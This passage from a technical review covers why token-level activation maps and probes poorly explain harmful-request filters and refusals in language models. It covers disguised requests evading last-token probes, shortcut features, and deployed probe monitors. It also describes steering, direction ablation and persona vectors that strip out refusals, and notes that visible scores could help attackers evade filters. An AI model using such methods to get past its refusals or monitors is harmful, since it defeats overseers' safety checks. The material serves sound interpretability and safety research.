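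Averaging token scores also works poorly on long texts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested filters for requests about cyberattacks, some of which the researchers had placed within long computer code. The ordinary long prompts in the same evaluation averaged over 900,000 tokens. If each token in a ten-token phrase scores 20 and 900,000 other tokens score 0, the mean is about 0.0002. A filter that uses the mean would not flag this text, even though a map would show the phrase in bright red.

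The mean probe missed 99.1% of the attacks in long prompts, and an attention-weighted probe missed 87.9%. A probe that combined attention weights with rolling windows of ten tokens missed 3.0% and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts. A probe that took the maximum of a running average, weighted toward recent tokens, also caught nearly all the long attacks, but it flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security.

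### When the last token scores low

A last-token probe relies on the model having gathered everything relevant by the end of the prompt. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested this assumption on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes had been trained on plainly worded harmful requests and harmless ones. Doda placed held-out harmful requests inside longer texts meant to disguise them.

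| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Disguised harmful requests | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more of the disguised requests but also flag more prompts like the Python question. Giving the probe more capacity didn't reliably help either. When Doda increased the width of the probe's internal layer from 64 to 1,024, detection of disguised requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama but fell from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3.

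Doda next applied the same probes to every token of the prompt. The original request could be located in 279 of the disguised requests that the probes had missed. In all 279, the probe scored high at the tokens of the request and low at the final token. A map would show the harmful request in red and the final token as pale, which suggests that the filter missed these requests because it used the score at the final token.

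A red cell over the harmful request is poor evidence that the probe recognised the harm there, because harmless prompts have red cells too. When Doda used the highest score at any token, the probes flagged every disguised request, but also every harmless XSTest prompt. On Llama, the average XSTest prompt scored 0.998 at its highest-scoring token and 0.229 at its last. The probes were trained only on final tokens, so their training did not require sensible scores at other tokens.

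The sequence of activations was more informative than any single high score. Doda reduced each activation to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as a series of moves between a few unobserved states. One learned from plain harmful prompts and the other from harmless ones. A new prompt z of T tokens gets the score

s(z) = (1/T) [log p_harmful(z) − log p_harmless(z)]

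so a positive score means that the sequence fits the harmful model better. This method caught 94% of the disguised requests that the Llama probe had missed, 90% for Mistral and 95% for OLMo3. It flagged between 6% and 15% of the XSTest prompts, fewer than the original probes did. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool, and it hasn't faced attackers who know how it works. It does show that the activations contained usable evidence that the last-token probes missed.

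### Accurate verdicts from shortcuts

A filter can also give the right verdict because of a feature that merely accompanies harm in its training and test data. Mismatched prompt sets are one source of such shortcuts. Dividing the score exactly among the tokens doesn't reveal these shortcuts, because it shows that a phrase raised the score but not whether the probe responded to the phrase's meaning, style or topic.

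Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, examined filters meant to check whether a case breaks a written rule. In one example, a company kept personal data for 400 days under a rule requiring deletion within 90. A filter correctly flagged the case, but it also did so when the researchers replaced the rule with an unrelated one or removed it.

Deleting, shuffling or replacing the rules left accuracy unchanged for every fast filter the researchers tested, including their own probe, a difference of means fitted on ten pairs of examples. Some of the text filters never receive the rule, so changing it could not affect them. But one filter that does receive it identified the position of the relevant clause 91% to 95% of the time, and still barely changed its verdict when the researchers swapped that clause for one that permitted the conduct. Its success in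 locating the clause was therefore not evidence that its verdict depended on it. A map that shows the words of a rule in red could likewise suggest that the verdict depended on the rule when it did not.

The probe relied on more than matching words. When Sadhu and colleagues trained it on other kinds of data and tested it on the regulatory cases, its AUROC was 0.783, compared with 0.523 for a classifier based on word counts. Averaged over eleven datasets, however, both scored 0.728. The probe seems to detect a general sign of wrongdoing, which is useful for screening but doesn't show that a particular rule was broken.

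Zhang and colleagues studied the same issue with images. Asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food and dangerous if the food is spoiled, while asking for a description is harmless either way. A good filter must therefore consider both the image and the request. In all five public test sets they examined, the image alone revealed much about whether an example was safe. In three of them, simple colour statistics separated safe from unsafe examples with an AUROC between 0.89 and 1.00.

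Pairing the same photograph with a harmless and a harmful request removes that shortcut, but a probe can still tell the two requests apart by their wording alone. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe given the requests with a blank grey image instead of the photograph reached an AUROC of 0.965, slightly higher than the 0.939 of a probe that was also given the photograph.

To rule out the shortcuts of using only the image or only the text, the researchers built groups of four examples by pairing each of two scenes, one safe and one hazardous, with each of two requests, one to describe and one to act. Only the request to act on the hazardous scene is unsafe. A filter that uses only the image gives the same score to both requests about the hazardous scene, so it can rank the unsafe example first at most half the time. The same limit applies to a filter that uses only the text. Probes with access to both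 the image and the text ranked the unsafe example first in 95.8% of groups on Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% on a smaller model.

The activations therefore contain information about both the scene and the request. But joining separately computed image and text activations end to end gave 93.0% and 85.9%, so most of the result can be obtained without the model combining the two. When Zhang and colleagues transferred probes from one public test set to another, the AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.67. High accuracy on one test set was therefore weak evidence that a probe would work elsewhere.

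Filters that read only text have similar weaknesses. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) tested a text classifier on 238 harmless questions about law and compliance, such as whether posting radical slogans would be a crime under a particular article. The classifier wrongly flagged 35.7% of them, which Chen considers consistent with relying too heavily on alarming keywords. After training on similar questions, it flagged one. When a map marks "kill" in red in a false alarm, this may likewise mean that the training data contained too few harmless questions with that word, and developers can add more.

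### Filters in production

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that Google DeepMind has deployed probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect attempts at misuse. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic has tested a system containing probes in a shadow deployment, where the system scored real conversations without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic.

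In Anthropic's system, a linear probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model trained as a classifier. A map of the first probe can explain why an exchange went to the second stage, but not why the second stage flagged it, because part of that verdict comes from a language model whose output has no simple formula.

Google DeepMind evaluated a similar combination, in which the probe classifies requests when its score is very low or very high and a language model classifies the rest. With the language model handling about 8% of requests, the error rate was lower than for either method alone. Those requests probably most need an explanation, because the probe's score does not determine the verdict.

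The threshold also reflects a choice about which errors matter most. When Google DeepMind's researchers set it, they gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, because real attacks are rare. A developer who cared more about missed attacks could set a lower threshold and flag requests that now pass, even though every token score would stay the same. A complete explanation of an alarm must include this choice, which token maps don't show.

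It is unclear whether operators or users of either system ever see token-level scores. Research tools display them; Bajwa and Poesio's interface, for example, shows them for any conversation a user pastes in. A reviewer could use a rolling probe's highest-scoring window to quickly find the passage that needs checking. Showing the same scores to the public would be riskier, because someone trying to get past the filter could use them to work out which words to change.

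## Testing whether the highlighted activity causes the decision

A probe's scores cause its alarm by construction, but the scores on a refusal map may not cause the refusal. Suppose the word "kill" raises the harmfulness score of the Python question and also triggers a refusal by some other route. The map would look the same as if the harmfulness signal had caused the refusal. To tell the two cases apart, researchers change the activations while the model is running and see whether the reply changes.

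### Four tests of a direction

Zou and colleagues sorted the possible experiments into four types:

| Test | Procedure | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Predict the concept from projection scores on new examples | The concept is readable |
| Manipulation | Strengthen or suppress the activity along the direction | Changing the activity changes behaviour |
| Termination | Remove the activity and measure what gets worse, as in a lesion study | The activity is necessary |
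| Recovery | Remove the concept completely, then restore only this activity, as in a genetic rescue experiment | The activity is sufficient |

A map on its own provides correlation at best.

Manipulation usually takes the form of steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the activation or subtracts it:

h′ = h ± a v

Termination removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction and keeps the rest:

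h′ = h − (h · v / |v|²) v

In the toy model with the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the activation above "kill" is (2, 3, 0) and scores 3.6. Removing the direction changes this activation to (−0.16, 0.12, 0), which scores 0. The activation above "process" changes from (1, 1, 4) to (0.16, −0.12, 4). It keeps its large third number because the direction's third number is 0. The researcher then runs the remaining layers on the altered activations.

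Zou and colleagues applied the first three tests to several directions for utility in a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters. For manipulation, they cut off 250 scenarios midway and had the model continue each one twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A sentiment classifier then judged whether the continuation with the direction added was more positive. For termination, they projected the direction out and measured how much accuracy fell.

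The direction from logistic regression classified best but hardly changed the model's behaviour. The toy model suggests one possible reason, which is that a good classifier gives little weight to noisy signals that the model may still use. In the toy model, the logistic regression direction was about (1.00, 0.08, 0), and the second number was the noisy one. Adding 5 units of this direction raises the second number by only 0.4, while adding 5 units of the difference of means raises it by 4. If later layers rely on the second number, the logistic regression direction would therefore have less effect on behaviour.

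Zou and colleagues also tested a direction they called Prompt Difference. It worked well for classification and steering, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. The model may have held the same information along other directions too, so failing the termination test doesn't prove that a direction is unused. The difference of means did best across the three tests. This is mildly reassuring for refusal maps, which mostly use this method, although the comparison covered only one model and a concept other than refusal.

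### Harmful answers despite a harmful reading

In Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, a readable harmfulness signal was not enough to cause a refusal. Zou and colleagues fitted a harmfulness direction on 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions, and it classified new instructions with over 90% accuracy. They then altered the instructions in two ways that can get past refusal training. The model complied with about half of the harmful requests after one alteration and with the vast majority after the other, although the direction still separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy.

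They concluded that the model complied for some reason other than mistaking the requests for harmless ones. That is plausible, but a classifier's accuracy doesn't measure how strong the signal was. If an alteration lowered the average score for harmful requests from 7 to 4 and left the average for harmless requests at 2, a classifier could still tell the groups apart, but later layers would receive a much weaker signal.

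Their next experiment suggests that strength does matter. They amplified whichever side of the direction an activation was already on:

h′ = h + sign(h · v) v

Altering the activations makes harmful-looking ones look more harmful and harmless-looking ones look more harmless. On 500 new instructions, half of them harmful, refusals of harmful requests rose from 65% to 84% under one alteration and from 16% to 83% under the other. The model still followed 96% and 92% of the harmless instructions, respectively, down from 98% in both cases. So the direction could influence refusal, even though at its ordinary strength it had often been too weak to cause a refusal.

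*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) found a similar gap in models that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. By layer 16, a probe at the last token of the prompt detected harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.946. However, 62 of 200 harmful prompts scored as dangerous at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer. The gap may be smaller in ordinary models, because skipping layers makes a model less safe. On one set of difficult requests, it raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rate of harmful answers from 8.33% to 41.67%.

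Li and Harris then changed whether a single later layer ran while the model processed the prompt. In six combinations of prompt and layer, skipping the layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer. In one, running a layer that the model would have skipped turned a harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals stayed the same. Later layers can therefore reverse the outcome after harm has become readable, but changing a single layer rarely did so. Skipping a layer removes everything it computes, so these reversals don't show that the layer was passing on the harmfulness signal in particular.

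Li and Harris ran a more targeted experiment with two requests, one for a tutorial on finding and repairing authentication flaws and the other for a tutorial on exploiting them. They replaced the harmless request's activation at its last token in layer 16 with the harmful request's activation. The model then began by saying that it was not capable of providing tutorials, but went on to explain how to repair the flaws. A random replacement of the same length did not produce this opening. The experiment used only one pair of prompts and produced only a partial refusal, but it suggests that the transferred activation pushed the model towards refusing without replacing its information about the task.

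Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, report a clearer case of a signal that is readable but apparently unused. They studied state-space models, which process text by updating a running state rather than using attention. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, the step size controls how much each token changes that state. A probe on the step sizes separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 1.00. On prompts matched for wording, the probe still reached 0.95, while a classifier limited to surface features reached 0.54.

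Bosco and Srinivasan then forced the step size to a constant, which erased the signal there, and the model's refusals did not change. A map of the step sizes could therefore pass the controls for wording and still highlight a place that the refusals do not depend on. In the same model, they also found the split between classifying and steering that Zou and colleagues had found for utility. Amplifying the direction that Bosco and Srinivasan's harm detector used did not control refusal, but amplifying a difference of means did.

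### The case for a single refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues made the best-known case that a direction causes refusals. For each chat model they studied, they computed the direction by subtracting the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean activation on harmful ones. They then removed it from the activations at every layer and token while the model responded to 100 harmful instructions. The unaltered models refused nearly all of these, but removing the direction reduced refusals and led the models to give unsafe answers. Adding the direction to the activations on harmless instructions made the models refuse those too.

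Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. They ran what Zou and colleagues call a termination test and a manipulation test. A recovery test would be stricter, because it requires removing everything that contributes to refusal and then restoring refusal with this direction alone. Adding the direction to a harmless prompt shows that it can produce a refusal, but not that it caused the mistaken refusal of the Python question.

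The experiment also tested a direction rather than any individual cell of a map. If a model answers the Python question once the direction is removed from every layer and token, the bright cell over "kill" at layer 12 may still have played no part in the refusal. Testing that cell requires changing only that cell. A small effect would be hard to interpret, since attention can copy the same information from other tokens.

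Removal experiments need a random direction as a control, because any damage to the activations might weaken refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan took the refusal direction of Llama-3.1-8B, rotated it to fit the activations of models with other architectures, and removed it there. They compared this with removing a random direction that they had carried over in the same way. The percentages are the shares of harmful prompts that received an unsafe answer:

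| Model and place of removal | No removal | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, block output | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6, time-mix output | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In Falcon-Mamba, removing a random direction had no harmful effect, so the increase is good evidence that the refusal direction matters. In RWKV-6, removing a random direction produced more than half of the increase, so anyone who had tested only the refusal direction would have greatly overestimated its role. The two rows for Zamba2, which combines attention with a state-space design, show that the result can also depend on where in the network the researcher removes the direction.

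### Several directions

A direction can be necessary and sufficient in these experiments without being the only one. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* distinguished harmfulness from refusal, and other studies divide refusal itself. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises a 2025 result by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found whole cones of directions that mediate refusal. A cone contains every combination

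a v₁ + b v₂

of its basic directions with a and b not negative, and a cone may have more than two basic directions. Steering along any of these combinations can produce refusals.

The colours of a refusal map therefore depend on which direction is used to make it. Suppose v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular and each can cause a refusal. An activation that extends 5 units along v₁ and none along v₂ is deep red on a map made with v₁ and blank on a map made with v₂. Both directions would pass the same steering test, so the test can't determine which map to draw. *Minionese* also reports a warning from that work against counting mechanisms by angle alone, because two directions that look independent may still interact through the nonlinear parts of the network.

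*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Refusals based on safety or content policy had similar directions, while refusals due to a missing ability or a request that was too vague had more distant ones. Steering with the different directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusing harmless ones, but removing a direction left other refusal components in place. The paper's explanation is that refusals share a core of sparse autoencoder features, while features specific to each category shape the style of the refusal.

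Geometry may explain part of the difference between steering and removal. If two refusal directions have a cosine of 0.8, adding one unit of the first also raises the score on the second by 0.8, so steering with either has similar effects. But if an activation lies along the second direction, removing the first leaves a vector that is still √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 times as long as the original.

The effect could be larger for mistaken refusals. Maskey and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.41 between the directions for over-refusal and correct refusal, so removing the standard refusal direction would leave about 91% of the length of a shift towards over-refusal. If the model then still refused the Python question, a researcher could wrongly conclude that its refusal did not depend on a linear direction.

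### Refusal depends on persona

Even a strong refusal signal in the middle layers may not lead to a refusal, because something later in the network can override it. Zhong and Li tested this with a persona direction, which they computed by comparing a model's activations under instructions to be compliant and under opposite instructions. They added it at layer 20 while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded to 313 harmful prompts. In further runs, they also removed the persona direction, or a random one, at a chosen layer:

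| Condition | Llama refusals | Qwen refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Refusals in Llama recovered to 96.8% when Zhong and Li added the persona vector at layer 20 and immediately projected it out at the same layer. This result shows little, because the projection mostly just undid their own intervention. The result for layer 22 is more informative. Two more layers had by then processed the altered activations, and removing the direction still restored most refusals. Removing it at layer 24 restored only about half of them, perhaps because the intermediate layers had already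 turned the persona signal into something else.

Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts after the model has computed the refusal. In support, they tried to restore refusals in Llama by also adding the refusal direction. Adding it at layer 14 left the refusal rate at 2.6%, while adding it at layer 22 raised the rate to 42.8%, and adding it at both layers 22 and 24 raised it to 65.5%. But part of the conclusion follows from the design, because a vector added at layer 20 cannot change how earlier layers process the prompt, so the suppression had to happen late.

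Because of that design, a refusal map of the prompt up to layer 19 would be identical with and without the persona vector. Such a map could not explain why Llama refused nearly every request in one case and almost none in the other.

It is less clear how often this happens without steering. Only 42.2% of Llama's replies under the persona vector were real compliance, and 56.2% were degenerate, which includes incoherent text. None of the eleven conditions added a random vector of the same length, so some of the lost refusals may have come from the vector's length rather than its direction. Zhong and Li argue that the persona vector does not simply cancel the refusal signal, because the persona and refusal directions are close to perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.18 in Llama. But a long enough vector could still cancel much of it. At that cosine, a vector 50 units long would lower the refusal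 score by 9.

### Which parts of a direction matter

All of these experiments treat a direction as a single unit. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, divided a direction for truth, rather than refusal, into smaller parts and measured which parts affected the model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to respond deceptively to 1,600 factual statements and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". Their probe used the activation at the last prompt token in layer 20 and separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

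To divide the probe's direction, they used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. The autoencoder approximates an activation as a sum

h ≈ Σ_i f_i d_i

where d_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is how active the feature is. The probe's score then splits in the same way:

w · h ≈ Σ_i f_i (w · d_i)

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features twice. The probe ranking used the size of w · d_i, which measures how strongly the probe's weights respond to a feature. The model ranking used the gradient, which estimates how much a tiny change in a feature would shift the model's preference between its two answers:

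A_i = average of |∂M/∂f_i|, where M = score for "True" − score for "False"

The two rankings had little in common. Of the 100 features that the probe weights most heavily, only 12 were also in the top 100 of the model ranking. Chance would produce an overlap of 0.6. The overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for shorter and longer lists, and the correlation between the two full rankings was 0.10.

They next removed groups of features by subtracting their contributions f_i d_i from the activation, and counted how many answers flipped. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and random features flipped 1%. The 27% came from removing 54 shared features, while 16 of them flipped 13%. A fairer comparison removes 16 features each time and averages over five runs:

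| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest in the probe ranking | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest in the model ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features that aligned best with the probe shifted the probe's score three times as much as removing the shared features did, but flipped only half as many answers. It flipped fewer answers even though it took away more of the activation's length (13.9%, compared with 5.7% for the shared features). The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips were not caused by broken output.

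The probe ranking has a weakness because it leaves out whether a feature is active. A feature with an alignment of 5 contributes nothing to the score if its activity is 0, whereas one with an alignment of 1 and an activity of 8 contributes 8. To account for activity, Tiwari and colleagues trained a filter to pick the features that contributed most to the probe's actual scores. Removing 16 of these flipped 17.6% of the answers, nearly as many as the 18.1% flipped by removing the probe's entire direction. An activation map colours w · h, which includes how active each feature is, so the failure of the probe ranking is a stronger objection to interpreting a probe's weights alone than to interpreting a map of its scores.

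The probe's weights were a poor guide for another reason. Tiwari and colleagues left a logistic-regression probe out of the main analysis because its most important features depended on how strongly they penalised large weights. Its training accuracy was at least 98% at every setting, but only about four of the 30 features with the largest weights under the strongest penalty were also in the top 30 without a penalty. Two similarly accurate probes could therefore give very different accounts of what the model represents.

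Removing the whole truth direction left about 82% of the answers unchanged, although the probe had an AUROC of 0.98. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the intervention only pushed the model towards saying "False" and did not make it honest.

When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features. They used one model, one layer and one main task, and they caution that the result may not carry over to others. It does not establish that 12% of a refusal direction matters.

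### When the intervention misleads

Steering can push activations to values that never occur in ordinary use. In the toy model, the average harmful prompt scores 6.4. If a researcher adds 20 units to that, the later layers receive a score of 26.4, and their response may be poor evidence of how they handle real prompts.

Sometimes the output becomes incoherent. One of the steering methods that Bosco and Srinivasan tested on Falcon-Mamba was meant to make the model refuse harmful requests. Only 9.5% of the model's replies were coherent, but the automatic judge classified 100% of them as compliance because it counted repetitive, broken text as compliance. Refusals, real answers and broken text need separate counts, as in Zhong and Li's study.

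The failure came from the direction, not from where the researchers applied it. At the same strength, a direction computed from a block's own output cut unsafe replies to 6.0%, whether they added it at the block output or to the residual stream. A direction computed from the residual stream left the figure at 100%. The pattern was weaker in Mistral-7B, an ordinary transformer, with 15.0% and 23.0% for the first direction and 48.0% for the second. Directions from the residual stream can work at a narrow range of lower strengths, and Arditi and colleagues used one successfully. Most refusal maps colour the residual stream, so when a steering test using a direction from it fails, the result may only show that the strength was too high.

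Even when steering along a direction changes a decision and the model's behaviour stays coherent, the decision may ordinarily depend on something else. Zou and colleagues found that a Llama 2 chat model normally complied with none of a set of harmful requests, but complied with all of them when they added a happiness direction. This doesn't establish that the model normally refuses because it isn't happy enough.

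Removal has its own difficulty, because a score of 0 does not necessarily mean that a concept is absent. The average harmless prompt in the toy model scores 1.4, so setting every score to 0 makes activations less harmful-looking than those of an ordinary harmless prompt. This can matter a great deal, as with the extreme values in Llama-2-7B, which Sun and colleagues could safely replace with averages but not with zeros. A gentler form of removal sets the score to a typical harmless value m. For a direction of length 1, the formula is

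h′ = h − (h · v − m) v

Activation patching keeps the values realistic by taking them from another prompt. For example, the swap between the two authentication requests replaced a whole activation. A researcher can also patch only the part that lies along one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can change the output even if the direction doesn't carry the concept that the model uses, because the patch may work by activating a "dormant parallel pathway".

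An activation with two numbers is enough to show how. Suppose the first number is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, but no later layer uses it. The second number would cause a refusal if it rose to 1, but it is 0 on every ordinary prompt. The harmful activation is then (1, 0) and the harmless one (−1, 0). Now patch the harmless activation along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

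h′ = (−1, 0) + [v · ((1, 0) − (−1, 0))] v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The model refuses because the second number has risen to 1. That number never varies in normal use, so the model would have to refuse real harmful prompts by some other route. The patch appears to have transferred harmfulness because the diagonal direction distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, but that information comes from the first number, which has no effect on the output.

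A difference of means avoids the problem in this example. It points along (1, 0), and patching along it gives (1, 0), which has no effect. The risk is greatest when researchers search for a direction by its effect on the output, because the search can find one that works through a dormant pathway. Choosing the best of many candidate directions by how well they steer carries some of the same risk.

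Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the definition of an illusion is too broad and would also reject intuitive, desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions, but credited the examples with moving the field forward. Makelov and colleagues had claimed only that patching along a direction needs additional evidence, not that it is inherently unsound.

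A direction can still be a good explanation even if later layers ignore part of it. Suppose we change the example so that both numbers are +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and later layers use only the second. The diagonal direction again includes the unused first number. But patching (−1, −1) along it now gives (1, 1), which is exactly the activation of a real harmful prompt, and the second number causes refusals in normal use too. It therefore helps to check whether the patched activation resembles one that the model produces by itself. In the earlier example, (0, 1) matches no ordinary prompt.

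For the Python question, a researcher could apply this to a single cell of the map. Suppose the model refuses "How do I kill a Python process?" but answers "How do I end a Python process?", and the map is red at the last post-instruction token in layer 12. The researcher replaces the refusal score in that cell with the score from the "end" version and leaves every other number as it was:

h′ = h_kill + (h_end · v − h_kill · v) v

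If the model now answers, and patching along random directions doesn't have the same effect, the red cell probably contributed to the refusal. If the model still refuses, patching the whole activation at that cell would show whether the cell contributes through another direction.

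## Methods that measure influence instead of intensity

Patching one cell tests an explanation the researcher already has in mind. Attribution methods start from the output and estimate how much each word or internal component changed it. Researchers often draw the results in the same colours as an intensity map, but red then means that a word made the model more likely to refuse, not that its activation resembles the activations for harmful requests.

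### Changing a word and running the model again

The most direct method is to mask, delete or replace one token, run the model again and compare the refusal probabilities:

Δ_i = p(refusal, original prompt) − p(refusal, token i changed)

A positive Δ means that the token made a refusal more likely. Suppose that a model refuses the Python question 60% of the time. The table compares the toy map scores from earlier with three reruns, and all its numbers are invented:

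| Word | Score on the intensity map | Changed question | Refusal probability | Effect of the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How | 0.6 | Can I kill a Python process? | 55% | +5 points |
| kill | 3.6 | How do I stop a Python process? | 5% | +55 points |
| process | 1.4 | How do I kill a Python? | 80% | −20 points |

The map and the reruns give the same result for "kill" but different results for "process", which is pale red on the map even though it made a refusal less likely. Without "process", the question seems to be about a snake. The map could still accurately show the activation above "process", which may include information from "kill". If swapping "kill" for "stop" had lowered the refusal probability only to 55%, the map of the original question would look the same, but its brightest word would have had very little effect on the refusal probability.

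Longer prompts require more runs. Testing eight tokens one at a time takes nine runs, including one for the original prompt. If the researcher estimates each probability from 100 sampled replies, the test needs 900 replies, and the 5-point effect of "How" would still be within the sampling error. Calculating the probability that the reply begins with a word such as "Sorry" takes only one run per version, but it misses refusals that begin differently.

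Changing one word at a time also fails when two words are redundant. For example, if either "kill" or "killing" is enough to raise the refusal probability for "How do I kill a process that is killing my server?" from 5% to 60%, replacing only one of them changes nothing, so both get an effect of zero. Shapley values solve this by averaging a word's effect over all combinations of the other words, which here gives "kill" and "killing" 27.5 percentage points each. But the number of combinations doubles with each added token, reaching 256 for eight tokens, so practical methods use approximations.

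The measured effect also depends on the replacement word. Swapping "kill" for "murder", for example, might raise the refusal probability. In their survey of interpretation for safety, Lee and colleagues warn that masking and similar changes can produce unnatural text, unlike anything the model normally processes. The output may then change because the text is strange. Natural replacements like "stop" reduce this risk, but somebody has to choose them.

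### Gradients

A gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change without rerunning the model for every token. Let y be the output of interest, for instance the model's score for starting its reply with "Sorry" minus its score for "Sure". The attribution of token i at a given layer is the gradient times the activation:

a_i = h_i · ∂y/∂h_i

This method uses the same dot product as an intensity map, but the direction comes from the rest of the network and can change with every prompt and token. For a linear probe that averages over T tokens, the gradient is w/T at every token, so the method gives each token's exact contribution, leaving out the constant b. For a model's refusal, it gives only an approximation.

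One ordinary run and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients, cover every token and layer. The approximation can be very poor, though, when the output is already close to its maximum. Suppose that k measures how much of the word "kill" is present, from 0 to 1, and that the refusal probability is

p = σ(8k − 4)

The word "kill" raises p from 0.02 to 0.98, a difference of 0.96. But the curve is almost flat at k = 1, so the gradient times k is only 0.14. A map of these attributions would show "kill" as pale because the model was almost certain to refuse.

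Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, avoids this problem. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a blank, to the real input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · average of ∂y/∂x_i along the line

The attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for x and x′. In the example, averaging the gradient at four evenly spaced points (k = 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) gives 0.97. Real models usually need more points, and each point requires its own forward and backward pass.

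But the total doesn't determine each word's share. If the baseline for the Python question is the same question with "stop" in place of "kill", only that word differs, so "kill" gets the entire attribution and "process" gets zero. If the baseline is a row of blanks, "process" could get a positive or negative share. Both maps would be correct for their baselines. The points along the line are also artificial, because a vector halfway between a blank and "kill" isn't the vector of any word.

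### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights seem to measure influence, and a researcher can colour each word by the weight it gets from the last token of the prompt. This takes very little extra computation because the model already computes the weights.

A token with a large attention weight may still contribute very little to a head's output, because the head multiplies the weight by a transformed version of the token's vector. If "kill" has a weight of 0.7 but its transformed vector has a length of 0.1, it contributes a vector of length 0.07. Another word with a weight of 0.1 and a transformed vector of length 5 contributes a vector of length 0.5. The map also depends on how the researcher combines the weights, since a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 sets of them for each token.

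The dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions became well known in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks with an added attention layer. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads text word by word. The attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. Jain and Wallace could also often find very different weights that barely changed the prediction. If a network would make the same prediction about a film review whether it attended to "awful" or to "the", the weight on "awful" is a doubtful explanation of that prediction.

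In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative attention weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the network fixed. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so it might never produce such alternatives itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention. They then tested both sets of weights in a simple classifier that processes each word separately, and it performed better with the original weights. This suggests that ordinary training had put information about the words into the weights. On some of the tasks, equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned ones, so those tasks could not show much about attention.

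They also disagreed about what an explanation is. Jain and Wallace considered it a serious problem that other attention weights could produce the same output, while Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one. I think the stricter standard is usually right for safety decisions. A developer who wants to stop a model from refusing the Python question has to know which change would work, and a merely plausible account may point to the wrong word. But neither paper shows that attention weights are useless for generating hypotheses, and neither studied refusals in modern chat models.

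Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, used attention in this way and then tested the result. In three models that process text and images, they took harmful texts that the models refused and measured the share of the last token's attention that went to the harmful words at each layer. This share peaked around the layers where words like "sorry" first gained the most probability. They then blocked attention to the harmful words, five layers at a time. Refusals fell the most when they blocked it in those same layers.

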